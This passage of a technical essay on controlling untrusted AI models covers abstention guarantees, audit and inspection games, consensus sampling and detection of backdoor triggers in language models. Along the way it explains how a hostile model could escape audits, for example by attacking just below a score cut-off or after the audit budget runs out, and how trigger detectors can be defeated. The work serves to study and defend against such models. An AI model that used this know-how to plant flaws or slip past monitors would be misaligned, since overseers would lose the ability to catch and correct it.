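Including the theorem's constants and logarithms raises the 10 billion in the middle row to roughly 10 trillion. Much of this total comes from requiring rejections to be as rare as errors, and operators willing to defer a tenth of their ordinary work need far fewer examples. But an error allowance of 1 in 10,000 still permits one error in the run, and that error could be a hostile model's single attack.

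Just as many unlabelled inputs are needed, because the lower bound for a fixed batch of inputs depends on the smaller of the two samples. If operators have only the run's 10,000 tasks, that bound is on the order of $\sqrt{100/10{,}000}$, or 10 percent, for the hardest classes of rules.

These figures also assume that some rule in the class is always right. If the best available rule errs on 1 percent of both familiar and new inputs, no learner can guarantee that both rates will be below about 3.5 percent. A guarantee of 1 in 10,000 is possible only if the best rule errs no more than about once in 12.5 million inputs.

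Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, recovered the faster rate of $d/n$ by charging a fixed price for each abstention, as Chow's rule does. Their algorithm chooses the abstentions that minimise the worst loss under any rule that fits the labelled examples. If an abstention costs $\alpha$, an error costs 1 and an opponent alters a share $q$ of the inputs, the average loss is at most about

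$$\alpha q + \frac{2d \log_2 2n}{n}$$

With $d = 100$ and one altered input in 10,000, the first term is at most 0.0001 and the second is about 0.29. The guarantee holds whether or not the system gets the altered input right.

### Average error and a single catastrophe

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) set a stricter goal than ordinary online learning does. An agent faces $T$ tasks in a row and can either act or ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable outcome, and the agent's score is the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through the whole run. Its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own, and this total must shrink towards zero as $T$ grows. Ordinary online learning only requires the average regret per task to shrink towards zero, which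 allows any number of serious mistakes as long as they become a smaller share of the tasks.

In general, this is impossible without constant supervision. If the agent asks about a shrinking share of tasks, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, which means it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, where knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in the others. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but over a long run the risks add up to near certainty.

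Better guarantees are possible when the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that is learnable in the standard sense and similar inputs call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that learns this pattern by occasionally asking the mentor what to do. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action and the input is far from every earlier case in which the mentor took that action. Its total regret and the share of tasks on which it asks both go to zero as the run gets longer.

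They go to zero slowly, though. For inputs described by $m$ numerical features, the number of questions grows like $T^{(4m+1)/(4m+2)}$ and the regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2m+1)}$. With one feature and 10,000 tasks, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks about 2,200 questions and the regret is about 5 percent. With ten features, it asks about 8,000 questions and the regret is about 65 percent. An agent that asks questions on roughly four-fifths of its tasks and still has such a weak guarantee is hardly worth running, and describing a coding task would take far more than ten features.

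### SeqRejectron and long sequences of actions

When an AI agent carries out a job in many steps, one bad step can ruin all the later ones. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to such sequences. Its learner imitates an expert, using both situations and the expert's actions from a training environment but only situations from the new environment. A self-driving system, for example, might have footage and steering commands from cars in one city but only dashcam footage from another.

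The simplest approach runs Rejectron separately at each of a job's $H$ steps and gives each step $1/H$ of the total error allowance. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the inverse square of a step's allowance, so a 100-step job needs about 10,000 times as many as a one-step job.

SeqRejectron avoids this by judging a whole run at once. It collects every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that matches all the expert's demonstrations, then picks one to act and a small group of the others as validators. At each step, the system compares the acting policy's next action with the action each validator would take, and it stops at the first difference. Since all these policies fit the demonstrations equally well, a difference means that the demonstrations don't determine what to do next.

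The validators have to stop the run before the acting policy departs from the expert, even though nobody knows what the expert would do in the new environment. Suppose we draw $K$ validators and one challenger at random from the same pool of policies. By symmetry, the chance that the challenger disagrees with the acting policy before any validator does is at most $1/(K+1)$. The minimax theorem from game theory then gives a way to choose validators so that about the same bound holds for every policy in the pool, including the expert's. About 100 validators are enough to keep late stops to 1 percent of the recorded runs.

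This argument doesn't depend directly on the length of the job, because each run has only one first disagreement, however long it is. The rate of unnecessary stops in the training environment and the extra cost in the new one, as a share of the highest possible cost of a run, both shrink roughly as $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. Length can still matter indirectly, because the highest possible cost grows with the number of steps if every step can add to the cost, and $\log|\Pi|$ grows with the number of steps if each step has its own separate policy.

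A catastrophic act makes that highest cost much larger. Suppose one bad run can do as much damage as losing 4,000 tasks, and operators want the expected extra cost per run to be at most 0.4 of a task, or 1/10,000 of the highest cost. With $\log|\Pi| = 100$, the learner then needs on the order of 10 billion demonstrations, the same as Rejectron.

For policies that choose actions partly at random, Goel and colleagues also bound the loss over the entire run, including the part after the learner stops and the expert takes over. The learner therefore cannot do well by stopping just after it has created a hopeless situation. But the bound assumes that the expert who takes over is the one the learner was imitating, so it does not cover a handover to a weaker trusted party.

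They tested a simplified version on a simulated lunar lander, using 30 demonstrations without wind and 30 unlabelled runs with wind. With a suitable threshold and three validators, the system almost never handed over control in calm conditions but often did in wind. Wind affects the whole flight, so the validators had many steps to detect it.

### When the model is the opponent

All these theorems assume an honest learner, even when the inputs are hostile. When an untrusted model plants a flaw in a routine function, the learner is hostile and the input is ordinary, so abstaining on unfamiliar requests would not stop it. Asking the model itself to abstain would not help either, since the guarantees hold only if the learner actually runs the algorithm.

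Suppose instead that a separate, trusted gatekeeper program receives the finished code and judges it sound, judges it flawed or abstains, and the operators defer everything it does not judge sound. The gatekeeper is then the honest learner, and the code is its input. Past code of known quality supplies $P$, and whatever the untrusted model writes supplies $Q$. The model is now an opponent who chooses the inputs, which is the case Goldwasser and colleagues analysed. Their result holds even if the model knows the gatekeeper's training data and algorithm. It also holds if the gatekeeper has only ever seen sound code, as in the interval example with only "no" answers, which is useful to operators who have no real attacks to learn from.

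The remaining conditions are demanding. Someone trustworthy must label the training code correctly, and the difference between sound and flawed code must follow a rule from a fairly simple class. There is little reason to expect security flaws to follow such a rule. The search for rival rules may also be computationally impractical. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) showed that without assumptions about the distributions, even rejecting a whole batch of inputs is as hard as rejecting them one by one. Both are probably intractable even for rules that only compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off. For that class, the difficulty disappears if the learner can ask for the correct answers to inputs it chooses before it sees the new ones. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*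 (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) presented much faster algorithms for several classes, but they require the familiar inputs to follow a known, well-behaved distribution, such as the normal distribution, and ordinary code is not guaranteed to do so.

Even a gatekeeper that meets every condition is allowed some errors. A 1 percent error limit permits 100 errors in 10,000 functions, so the gatekeeper could miss a single planted flaw and stay within that limit. A hidden trigger would give the gatekeeper more to detect only if it left a trace in the inputs or the code.

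SeqRejectron's guarantee holds for any acting policy that matches the demonstrations, even one chosen by a hostile party, provided that a trusted program runs the validators and the agent sticks to that policy. But the class of policies, $\Pi$, must then include every policy the agent might follow. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about 11 billion. At that size, even a 1 percent allowance would require on the order of 100 trillion demonstrations.

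A gatekeeper can also compare models instead of inspecting their work. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a procedure that returns an output only if several models could plausibly have written it. The procedure draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes how likely each model was to produce it. It is more likely to discard the output and try again when the smallest of these probabilities are low relative to the average. After $R$ failed attempts, it abstains. If at least $s$ of the models are safe, the chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, even if the others are hostile and nobody knows which models are safe.

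This bound applies to each request separately, so a hostile model gains nothing by attacking only once. Suppose one of two models is trusted and would accidentally produce a given kind of flaw once in a million tasks. With $R = 10$, the chance that the system outputs such a flaw is at most 1 in 100,000 per task, whatever the untrusted model does. Over 10,000 tasks, the chance of at least one such flaw is at most 10 percent.

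The untrusted model can still force the procedure to abstain, in which case the trusted party does the work and only usefulness suffers. Usefulness also suffers when the procedure does not abstain, because it favours outputs that the trusted model might well have written itself. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss as unavoidable, since a model that is alone in producing brilliant answers could also be the malicious one. They note that the overlap between even honest language models' outputs can shrink exponentially with the length of the text. The procedure is therefore better suited to yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers than to long programs, where a more capable model has the most to add.

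## How far a limited number of audits goes

The theorems on abstention hold regardless of what an opponent wants. Another branch of theory covers opponents who weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the risk of being caught. It suits operators who can carefully check only a few pieces of work.

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a RAND Corporation memorandum, studies an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as goods from an assembly line under a treaty that limits military production. Ordinary sampling methods were not enough because the other side might tamper with the items to make a violation harder to find. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field that grew out of such arms control problems, including its later uses in accounting and environmental surveillance.

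In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party follows the rules, and that party chooses whether and when to break them. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes these games from quality control, where nobody plans the defects. Auditing an untrusted model is an inspection game if the model may be choosing when to attack.

### When a violation does not pay

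Suppose a violation gains the violator $G$ if nobody notices and costs $F$ if the inspector catches it, while honest behaviour brings nothing either way. If the inspector catches violations with probability $q$, the average gain is $(1-q)G - qF$, which is zero or less when

$$q \ge \frac{G}{G+F}$$

With $G = 1$ and $F = 9$, a 10 percent chance of detection is enough for deterrence. Avenhaus (2004) derives this condition in *Applications of Inspection Games* for a state bound by a disarmament treaty. Deterrence can work even when nine out of ten violations would go unnoticed, because the other party holds back if it expects no net gain from a violation.

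The same reasoning applies to ticket checks on public transport. If the fine is 20 times the fare, inspectors need to check one passenger in 20. Avenhaus reports that Munich's figures roughly met this condition. His model also predicted that fines would cover the cost of the checks, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half. One likely reason is that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time. The formula assumes that violators cannot tell which cases the inspector will check.

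Avenhaus also considers false accusations, which weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. If the inspector wrongly convicts an honest party 5 percent of the time and imposes the same penalty of 9, that party loses 0.45 on average, and the detection probability needed for deterrence rises from 10 to 14.5 percent.

Timing makes the inspector's problem harder. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe Dresher's game as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. Suppose there are two nights and one inspection, and the smuggler gains 1 by getting through and loses 1 if caught. If the inspector always came on the same night, the smuggler would choose the other. The inspector does best by coming on the first night with probability 1/3 and otherwise on the second. The smuggler then gains 1/3 on average, either by going on the first night or by waiting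 and going on the second only if the inspector came on the first.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves the game for any number of inspections $m$ and periods $n$. If getting caught brings no penalty beyond the failure itself, the inspector should choose the $m$ periods uniformly at random, and the chance of catching a single violation is $m/n$. The paper also allows for several violations, such as a series of thefts that together yield enough nuclear material for a bomb. If each penalty is proportional to the gain at stake, the best inspection probabilities do not depend on how many violations have already succeeded. This helps operators, who may not know about earlier successes.

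Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that the inspector does better by announcing the inspection probabilities and committing to them. The other party then behaves legally as long as any inspections remain, but violates freely once they run out. Operators should therefore keep the untrusted model from learning that the audit budget is spent. As a possible remedy, von Stengel suggests agreeing on an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number.

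### What a penalty could mean for an AI model

Operators who catch an AI model attacking can shut it down, retrain it or restrict its work. Unlike a fine for fare dodging, these measures penalize the model only if they interfere with its goals. A model that aimed to influence events over many years might lose a great deal, but it would lose very little if the operators were going to replace it next month anyway. Penalties would not deter a model that attacks whenever it meets a trigger, without weighing the consequences.

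The model's gain from a success is just as uncertain. If a success were worth 1,000 to the model instead of 1, and $F$ were still 9, the detection probability would have to be 99.1 percent. The model would also have to know roughly how likely detection is and expect the operators to act on what they found.

Avenhaus and Krieger's book separates two purposes of inspection, detection and deterrence. The best schedule for detecting a violation depends only on technical quantities, such as the chance that an inspection finds a violation that is present. A claim about deterrence also needs assumptions about what the inspected party values. Operators can estimate the technical quantities with test attacks, but they have no comparable way to measure a hostile model's $G$ and $F$. When they calculate safety, which already assumes a hostile model, they should therefore count only the attacks that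 audits would stop. Deterrence may also reduce the number of attacks, but relying on it requires an assumption about the model's aims, which the operators are unsure of.

### Fifty audits in 10,000 tasks

Suppose the trusted party can audit 50 of the 10,000 tasks in the running example, where attacks score 2 points higher than honest work on average. Assume for now that an audit always detects an attack. The last column gives the smallest penalty that would deter a model that knows these odds but cannot predict the score of its own work.

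| How operators choose the 50 audits | Chance of catching a single attack | Chance of catching at least one of ten independent attacks | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all tasks | 0.5% | 5% | 199 |
| At random from the 500 highest scores | 6% | 48% | about 15 |
| The 50 highest scores | 28% | 96% | about 2.5 |

Auditing the 50 highest-scoring tasks is over 50 times as effective as auditing at random. Picking cases from among the 500 highest-scoring tasks loses most of that advantage, though it may seem natural to a team working through a queue of flagged tasks.

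Audits work well against a frequent attacker, unless the attacks share a feature that the scoring program misses. Auditors also make mistakes. If they recognise only 70 percent of the attacks they examine, the figures in the bottom row fall to 20 percent for a single attack and 89 percent for ten.

The single attack escapes about seven times in ten even with perfect auditors, and no other way of using this score to pick 50 tasks would catch it more often. To catch it half the time, the trusted party would have to audit about 230 tasks.

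Choosing the 50 highest scores also requires waiting for all the scores. Operators who audit work as it arrives could instead audit every task that scores above 2.58, which about 50 honest tasks do in an average run. But the number varies, and if too many tasks exceed the threshold in the first half of a run, they could use up the audit budget and leave the second half unprotected.

### Dividing a budget when the other side adapts

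If auditors always check the top 50, an untrusted model that can predict scores can keep its attack just below the cut-off and be certain to escape. Any fixed order of priority has the same problem. Suppose a hospital's privacy office can check 50 alerts a day and receives 40 of type A and 40 of type B. If it always starts with type A, it checks all of those but only a quarter of type B, so a violator who knows this will choose an act that raises a type B alert. If the office tosses a coin each day to decide which type to check first, each alert has a 62.5 percent chance of being checked, and the violator gains nothing by choosing one type over the other.

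Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, built a policy of this kind for Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff open patient records about 1.8 million times on a workday and set off more than 30,000 alerts. The auditor checks alert types in a randomised order and caps the budget for each type, so that one common type cannot use up the whole budget. Finding the best caps is computationally hard even when the order is fixed, so the researchers used an approximate search. In tests on six weeks of hospital logs and a set of 1,000 credit applications, their policies clearly outperformed simpler ones that ignored how the violator would react.

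Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, assumed a stronger opponent, who sees every alert and knows which ones the defenders have investigated. This opponent also knows the defenders' randomised policy, but not the outcome of the next random draw. The paper's method starts with a few simple policies for each side and finds the best random mix of them. It then trains neural networks to find each side's best reply to the other's mix, adds these replies to the pool and repeats both steps until neither side improves, which took fewer than 15 rounds.

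In a test on a simulated computer network with about 92,000 false alerts every half hour and budgets of around 1,000 investigations, the method reduced losses by about half compared with spreading the budget evenly across types of alert. The even spread did much better than the detection software's built-in priorities, which left some types of alert almost unchecked. In a second test, on credit card fraud, the method typically beat the alternatives by at least 25 percent. But because it prepares for the cleverest opponent, it did less well against a simple one. When the simulated fraudster followed a simple greedy rule, an older method did 8 to 13 percent better.

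The gains in the network test probably overstate what operators could expect against a single planted flaw. Tong and colleagues count an attack as caught if the defenders investigate any one of its alerts, and the attacks in that test raised between 6 and about 2,300 alerts each. A planted flaw in one function produces only one suspicion score.

In the running example, operators could audit the 40 highest-scoring tasks and choose 10 more at random from the rest. This lowers the chance of catching an average attack only from 28 to 26 percent. But each task below the cut-off has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being audited, so a model that could predict its score could still attack below the cut-off with little risk of an audit. Randomising works much better for the hospital because its audit budget covers more than half of its alerts.

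In *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014), the defender chooses the size of the penalty together with the audit probabilities. A harsher penalty deters more, but it burdens the defender even if nobody breaks the rules, for example by making the workplace fearful and requiring spare staff to replace people who might be suspended. Since the defender's results can worsen and then improve again as the penalty rises, the algorithm tries many penalty levels and finds the best audit probabilities for each. Operators who intend to shut a model down after one confirmed attack have a similar burden, because they need a substitute ready.

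Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) found in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* that an audit budget can be too small to change anyone's behaviour. In their model, many people make claims to an agency that pays more for some claims than for others. The agency commits to an audit policy, and the claimants then settle into whichever stable pattern is worst for the agency.

Suppose 1,000 people can claim either 1 or 2, only some of them are entitled to 2, and an audit that exposes a false claim costs the claimant 4. If the agency audits high claims with probability $p$, a false one is worth $2 - 4p$ and an honest low claim is worth 1, so lying is worth less than honesty once $p$ exceeds a quarter. If everyone claims 2, reaching that probability takes more than 250 audits. With 250 or fewer, everyone can keep claiming 2, because the audits are spread too thinly for anyone to gain by switching to 1.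 The agency then does best by spending its whole budget on auditing the highest claims and collecting the penalties. With a larger budget, an efficient algorithm finds the best policy, which adjusts the audits to the pattern of claims. Doubling the penalty would halve the number of audits needed, so penalties can substitute for audits.

This result applies only loosely to one untrusted model, because it assumes a very large number of separate claimants and audits that never make mistakes. Das and colleagues leave small groups and imperfect audits to future work. But operators face a similar limit. If the model would gain 1 from an undetected attack on any task and lose 9 from a detected one, it expects no gain from attacking once the detection probability reaches 10 percent. With 50 audits, operators can maintain that probability on only 500 of the 10,000 tasks.

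Far fewer audits are needed if only a few tasks offer much to gain. Suppose an attack would gain 1 on 100 of the tasks but only 0.01 on the other 9,900. Deterrence then requires a detection probability of 10 percent on the first group, which takes 10 audits, and about 0.11 percent on the second, which takes 11. These 21 audits would be enough to deter a model with these payoffs from attacking on any task. Avenhaus describes the same principle for arms control inspectors, who should look hardest where a violation would be most profitable. This gives operators of an AI system a reason to limit how many tasks give the model access to anything important.

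### Auditing afterwards or deferring beforehand

Yan, Li and colleagues acknowledge that audits "do not directly prevent attacks". Audits let an organisation find a breach and respond before it gets worse. Tong and colleagues assume that an attack fails if defenders investigate its alerts in time, so their results apply to checks that come early enough to prevent the harm. *Timely inspection and deterrence* includes this condition in its game as a "critical time", the longest that inspectors can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to serve its purpose. If an attack does irreversible damage as soon as the code runs, the critical time is zero.

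In that case, 50 audits of the highest-scoring work stop the single attack 28 percent of the time if they take place before the code runs. If they take place a week later, they can't stop it, but the operators still find out what happened 28 percent of the time. Deferring and redoing the 500 highest-scoring tasks stops the attack 64 percent of the time and reduces usefulness by 2 percent.

Later audits make more sense when the damage is repairable. They leave honest work in place, so a false alarm wastes only the auditors' time. They also limit a model that keeps attacking. If each attack has a 28 percent chance of being caught and the audits follow promptly, the model makes three or four attacks on average by the time operators catch one, and all of them will have taken effect.

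*To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes how warnings about possible audits can deter violations. When a hospital employee makes a suspicious request for a patient's record, the system may warn that someone could investigate the access, and the employee can then withdraw the request. Suppose auditors can check only 5 percent of such requests, but violators withdraw only if the chance of a check is at least 10 percent. Without warnings, no violator withdraws. If the system instead warns a random half of these employees and the auditors check only requests that received a warning, a violator who is warned faces a 10 percent chance of a check and withdraws. The warnings therefore prevent half the violations.

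The researchers tested the idea on 10 million record accesses from Vanderbilt, which included more than 26,000 alerts. By the model's own measure, which penalized scaring off employees with a legitimate reason to see the record, warnings consistently gave the auditor better results than similar methods without them. But a warning helps only if the violator cares about getting caught, so it would not stop an untrusted model with nothing to lose.

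Operators can also combine deferral with audits. If the trusted party redoes the 500 highest-scoring tasks, it can use its 50 audits on the discarded originals that scored highest. In 28 percent of runs, the operators would then learn that there had been an attack.

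## Whether a hidden trigger can be recognised when it fires

Deferral and audits work only as well as the suspicion score they rely on, and in the examples so far that score came from the finished work. A planted flaw that looks like ordinary code will score low. But a model with a hidden trigger must internally distinguish the trigger from other inputs before it can behave differently. Operators with access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may be able to detect that step even when the output looks fine.

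### A game with one altered input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when such detection is possible in principle. They set up a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$.
2. Chance picks one input $x^*$ from that distribution to be the trigger.
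3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ that disagrees with $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and must say which.

The defender may examine the function in full and run it on any number of random inputs, but never sees the two functions side by side. Both belong to a known class, such as decision trees up to a certain size. Guessing is right half the time. With unlimited computing power, the best chance of being right that a defender can guarantee is

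$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the measure of complexity that also appears in Rejectron's guarantee, and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor".

The defender predicts what the original function would have answered and compares the prediction with the function's actual answer. Suppose $d$ is 10 and the alteration affects one input in 10,000. The defender runs the function on about 2,000 random inputs and gives the results to a standard learning method, which then predicts the answer to the input in question with an error rate of at most 0.5 percent. The sample has a nearly 20 percent chance of including an altered input, which could spoil the prediction. So the defender repeats the procedure many times with fresh samples and takes the majority prediction, since spoiled samples are almost never the majority. If most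 predictions contradict the function's actual answer, the defender concludes that the input is the trigger. By the constants in the proof, this conclusion is wrong at most about 1.5 percent of the time.

If the alteration affects only one input in a million, the defender can use samples of 200,000 and will be wrong at most about 0.015 percent of the time. Rarity helps this defender, although it mostly hurt the operators in the earlier calculations. Unlike the theorems on abstention, this theorem is about the trigger itself rather than an average over many inputs. The defender can also learn how the function treats ordinary inputs by running it, and the rarer the exceptions are, the more the defender can learn before meeting one.

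The defence fails when the class is so complex that any exception looks natural. If the class can label some set of $d$ inputs in every possible way, the attacker can restrict the game to those inputs and reverse the answer to one of them. The altered function is as normal as any other in the class and differs from the original on $1/d$ of those inputs. The largest such $d$ is the class's VC dimension, which could be as high as 16 billion for a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters. In that case, the theorem guarantees nothing better than random guessing against a model that attacks on one task in 10,000.

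### Why chance has to pick the trigger

The attacker must commit to the original function before learning what the trigger is. Without this rule, defence can be impossible even for very simple classes of functions. One example is the class of functions that return "yes" for exactly one input and "no" for all others, which has a VC dimension of 1. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original function that returns "yes" only for the trigger, and an altered function that returns "yes" only for some other random input. The defender would then see a function with a single "yes" and an input for which it returns "no", which looks exactly the same as an original function paired with a random input.

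In this example, the attacker removed an oddity from the function instead of adding one. The defence relies on the altered function being stranger than the original, which is reliably true only if the attacker had no chance to build the exception into the original.

### Defences that exist but take too long

The learning method behind the majority vote takes exponential time, so the theorem describes what a defender with unlimited computing power can do. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, the same approach gives an efficient defence for that class. But Christiano and colleagues proved that for general circuits, meaning any function that a reasonable number of logic gates can compute, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, including that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently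 tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

The altered circuit in the proof differs from the original on one input out of $2^n$, where $n$ is the length of the input in bits. Since $d$ grows far more slowly than $2^n$, the product $d\varepsilon$ is practically zero, and a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. The defender has all the information needed to recognise the trigger but cannot extract it in a reasonable time.

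Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit like this, but it could still produce a network that is obscure in a looser sense. How trained networks compute their answers remains an open research problem. Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game, because they have the training data and a record of the training process. In the circuit proof, a defender who had the secret key used to build the original function could easily find the trigger.

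Some defences do not need to learn the function. A decision tree reaches its answer by asking yes-or-no questions about the input, and the defender can count them. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 end points and all inputs are equally likely. A random input then has less than a 0.1 percent chance of reaching an end point 20 or more questions deep. If an attacker's alteration affects only one input in a trillion, the tree needs many questions to single those inputs out, so they almost always reach an end point more than 20 questions deep. The number of questions therefore works well as a suspicion score, and computing it takes no longer than running the tree once.

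Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic because they use how the function arrived at its answer. The researchers consider this kind of defence the most promising for detecting a deceptive AI model, though they have few examples. An obvious version for logical formulas looks for gates with unusual inputs, but Thomas Read found a counterexample on which it fails.

Judging a function without a particular input to examine can be even harder. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and two co-authors proved that an attacker can alter certain networks so that no efficient test can distinguish them from clean ones, again under cryptographic assumptions. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, points out that such results assume the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites Kaneko (2026), who argues that training on examples cannot install such a trigger,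 because a process that teaches a model to recognise a trigger is also a way to learn what the trigger is. If Kaneko is right, triggers that arise through training should be easier to detect than these worst-case results suggest.

### Finding a trigger before the model is used

The laboratory work goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave on a cue and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Researchers have since implanted triggers in many hundreds of models to test detectors. Some detectors decide whether a model has a trigger, some try to identify it, and others try to detect when it fires. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that finding a trigger and detecting the moment of defection are different problems. The difference matters greatly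 for deferral, because a result for the whole model is the same for all 10,000 tasks. Only a method that detects the trigger firing directly gives each task its own suspicion score.

Microsoft researchers have built a scanner for the first two jobs. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that models with implanted triggers tend to memorise the examples that taught them the trigger. Their scanner gets a model to reproduce memorised text, collects strings that keep recurring and checks which of them change the model's behaviour. It requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect.

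The researchers tested the scanner on 47 models with implanted triggers, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hostile phrase. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88 percent, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of these.

But all 41 models in the larger group had the same trigger and the same phrase, so the 88 percent is weak evidence of how well the scanner would find other triggers. The false alarm result is also uncertain, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5 percent of the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, adds that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger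 leads to a fixed response. It recommends combining the scanner with other defences.

The scanner often did not need to recover the exact implanted trigger, because inexact versions also set off the behaviour. In the smallest models, a single token (a word or part of a word) from the five-token trigger did so about half the time.

Khilar's method examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from the suspect's and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it. The raw ranking is nearly useless because any two clean models fine-tuned (trained further) from the same starting point give similar rankings. The method therefore looks for tokens that stand out in the suspect compared with a handful of clean models. In all 14 ordinary cases, the top token out of about 50,000 was part of the real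 trigger. An adjusted version for the simpler task of detecting whether a model had a trigger at all correctly classified all six clean models and every model with a trigger in the same test.

These models had only around 360 million parameters, and Khilar tested none above half a billion. Khilar cites another detector that reads weights, which went from perfect separation at 1.5 billion parameters to little better than chance at 7 billion. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the trigger.

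If operators know the trigger and can search for it, they can defer every task that contains it or remove it from the input. When Khilar deleted the recovered token from prompts given to six small models, the share of triggered prompts that produced the bad behaviour fell from 100 percent to 5 percent on average.

The largest test, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. The researchers released about 800 models with implanted triggers, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about. The best method tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often they brought out the behaviour. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and behaviour, but the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates, which a defender could not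 do. Three more sophisticated search methods never found the trigger, and instead found strings that break the model's safety training in general.

A first place in the ranking can also be meaningless. In one model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues note that a model so easily disrupted is itself suspicious, and operators might reasonably refuse to use it, but this does not help them decide which tasks to defer.

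A trigger may also be an idea that many different words can express, such as the year being 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such a trigger by working backwards from a known bad behaviour. Their methods worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

### Noticing the trigger as it fires

A method that monitors the model as it runs does not have to search through possible triggers, because the trigger is already in the input. One such method uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes detected when models with implanted triggers were about to defect, with an AUROC above 99 percent. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Some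 of these probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting statements that gave no information about the trigger.

In the running example, the suspicion score has an AUROC of about 92 percent, and attacks score an average of 2 standard deviations above honest work. If scores again follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 99 percent raises that gap to 3.3 standard deviations. The miss rate then falls from 36 to 5 percent at a deferral rate of 5 percent, and from 63 to about 17 percent at a deferral rate of 1 percent.

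Operators can also use the weights to decide what to watch for. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compare a fine-tuned model with the model it came from, find the main directions in which the weights changed, and monitor how strongly the activations line up with them. They report stopping up to 100 percent of triggered attacks with a false positive rate below 1 percent. Khilar gives the full range as 56 to 100 percent. Even at 56 percent, the method misses 44 percent of attacks, fewer than the 63 percent missed in the running example at the same deferral rate. According to Khilar, however, the method can detect only behaviours that appear in its calibration data, which may well not include a rare trigger.

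*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. A publicly available model, assumed to be clean, is trained to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This copy learns how the suspect model handles ordinary prompts, but not what it does when the trigger appears. Each new prompt is then scored by the difference between the two models' activations. The score is available before the suspect model writes anything, which is when operators need to decide whether to hand the task to a trusted model or person.

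The researchers tested 12 suspect models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows eight of them. The figures are average scores, measured in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A near miss is a prompt that resembles the trigger but should not set it off.

| Hidden behaviour | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes a villain when the user is obsessive about Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
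| Gives slanted policy advice to federal employees | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Repeats a fixed phrase after a fixed marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Drops its safety refusals after an exact string | 64.6 | 8.2 |
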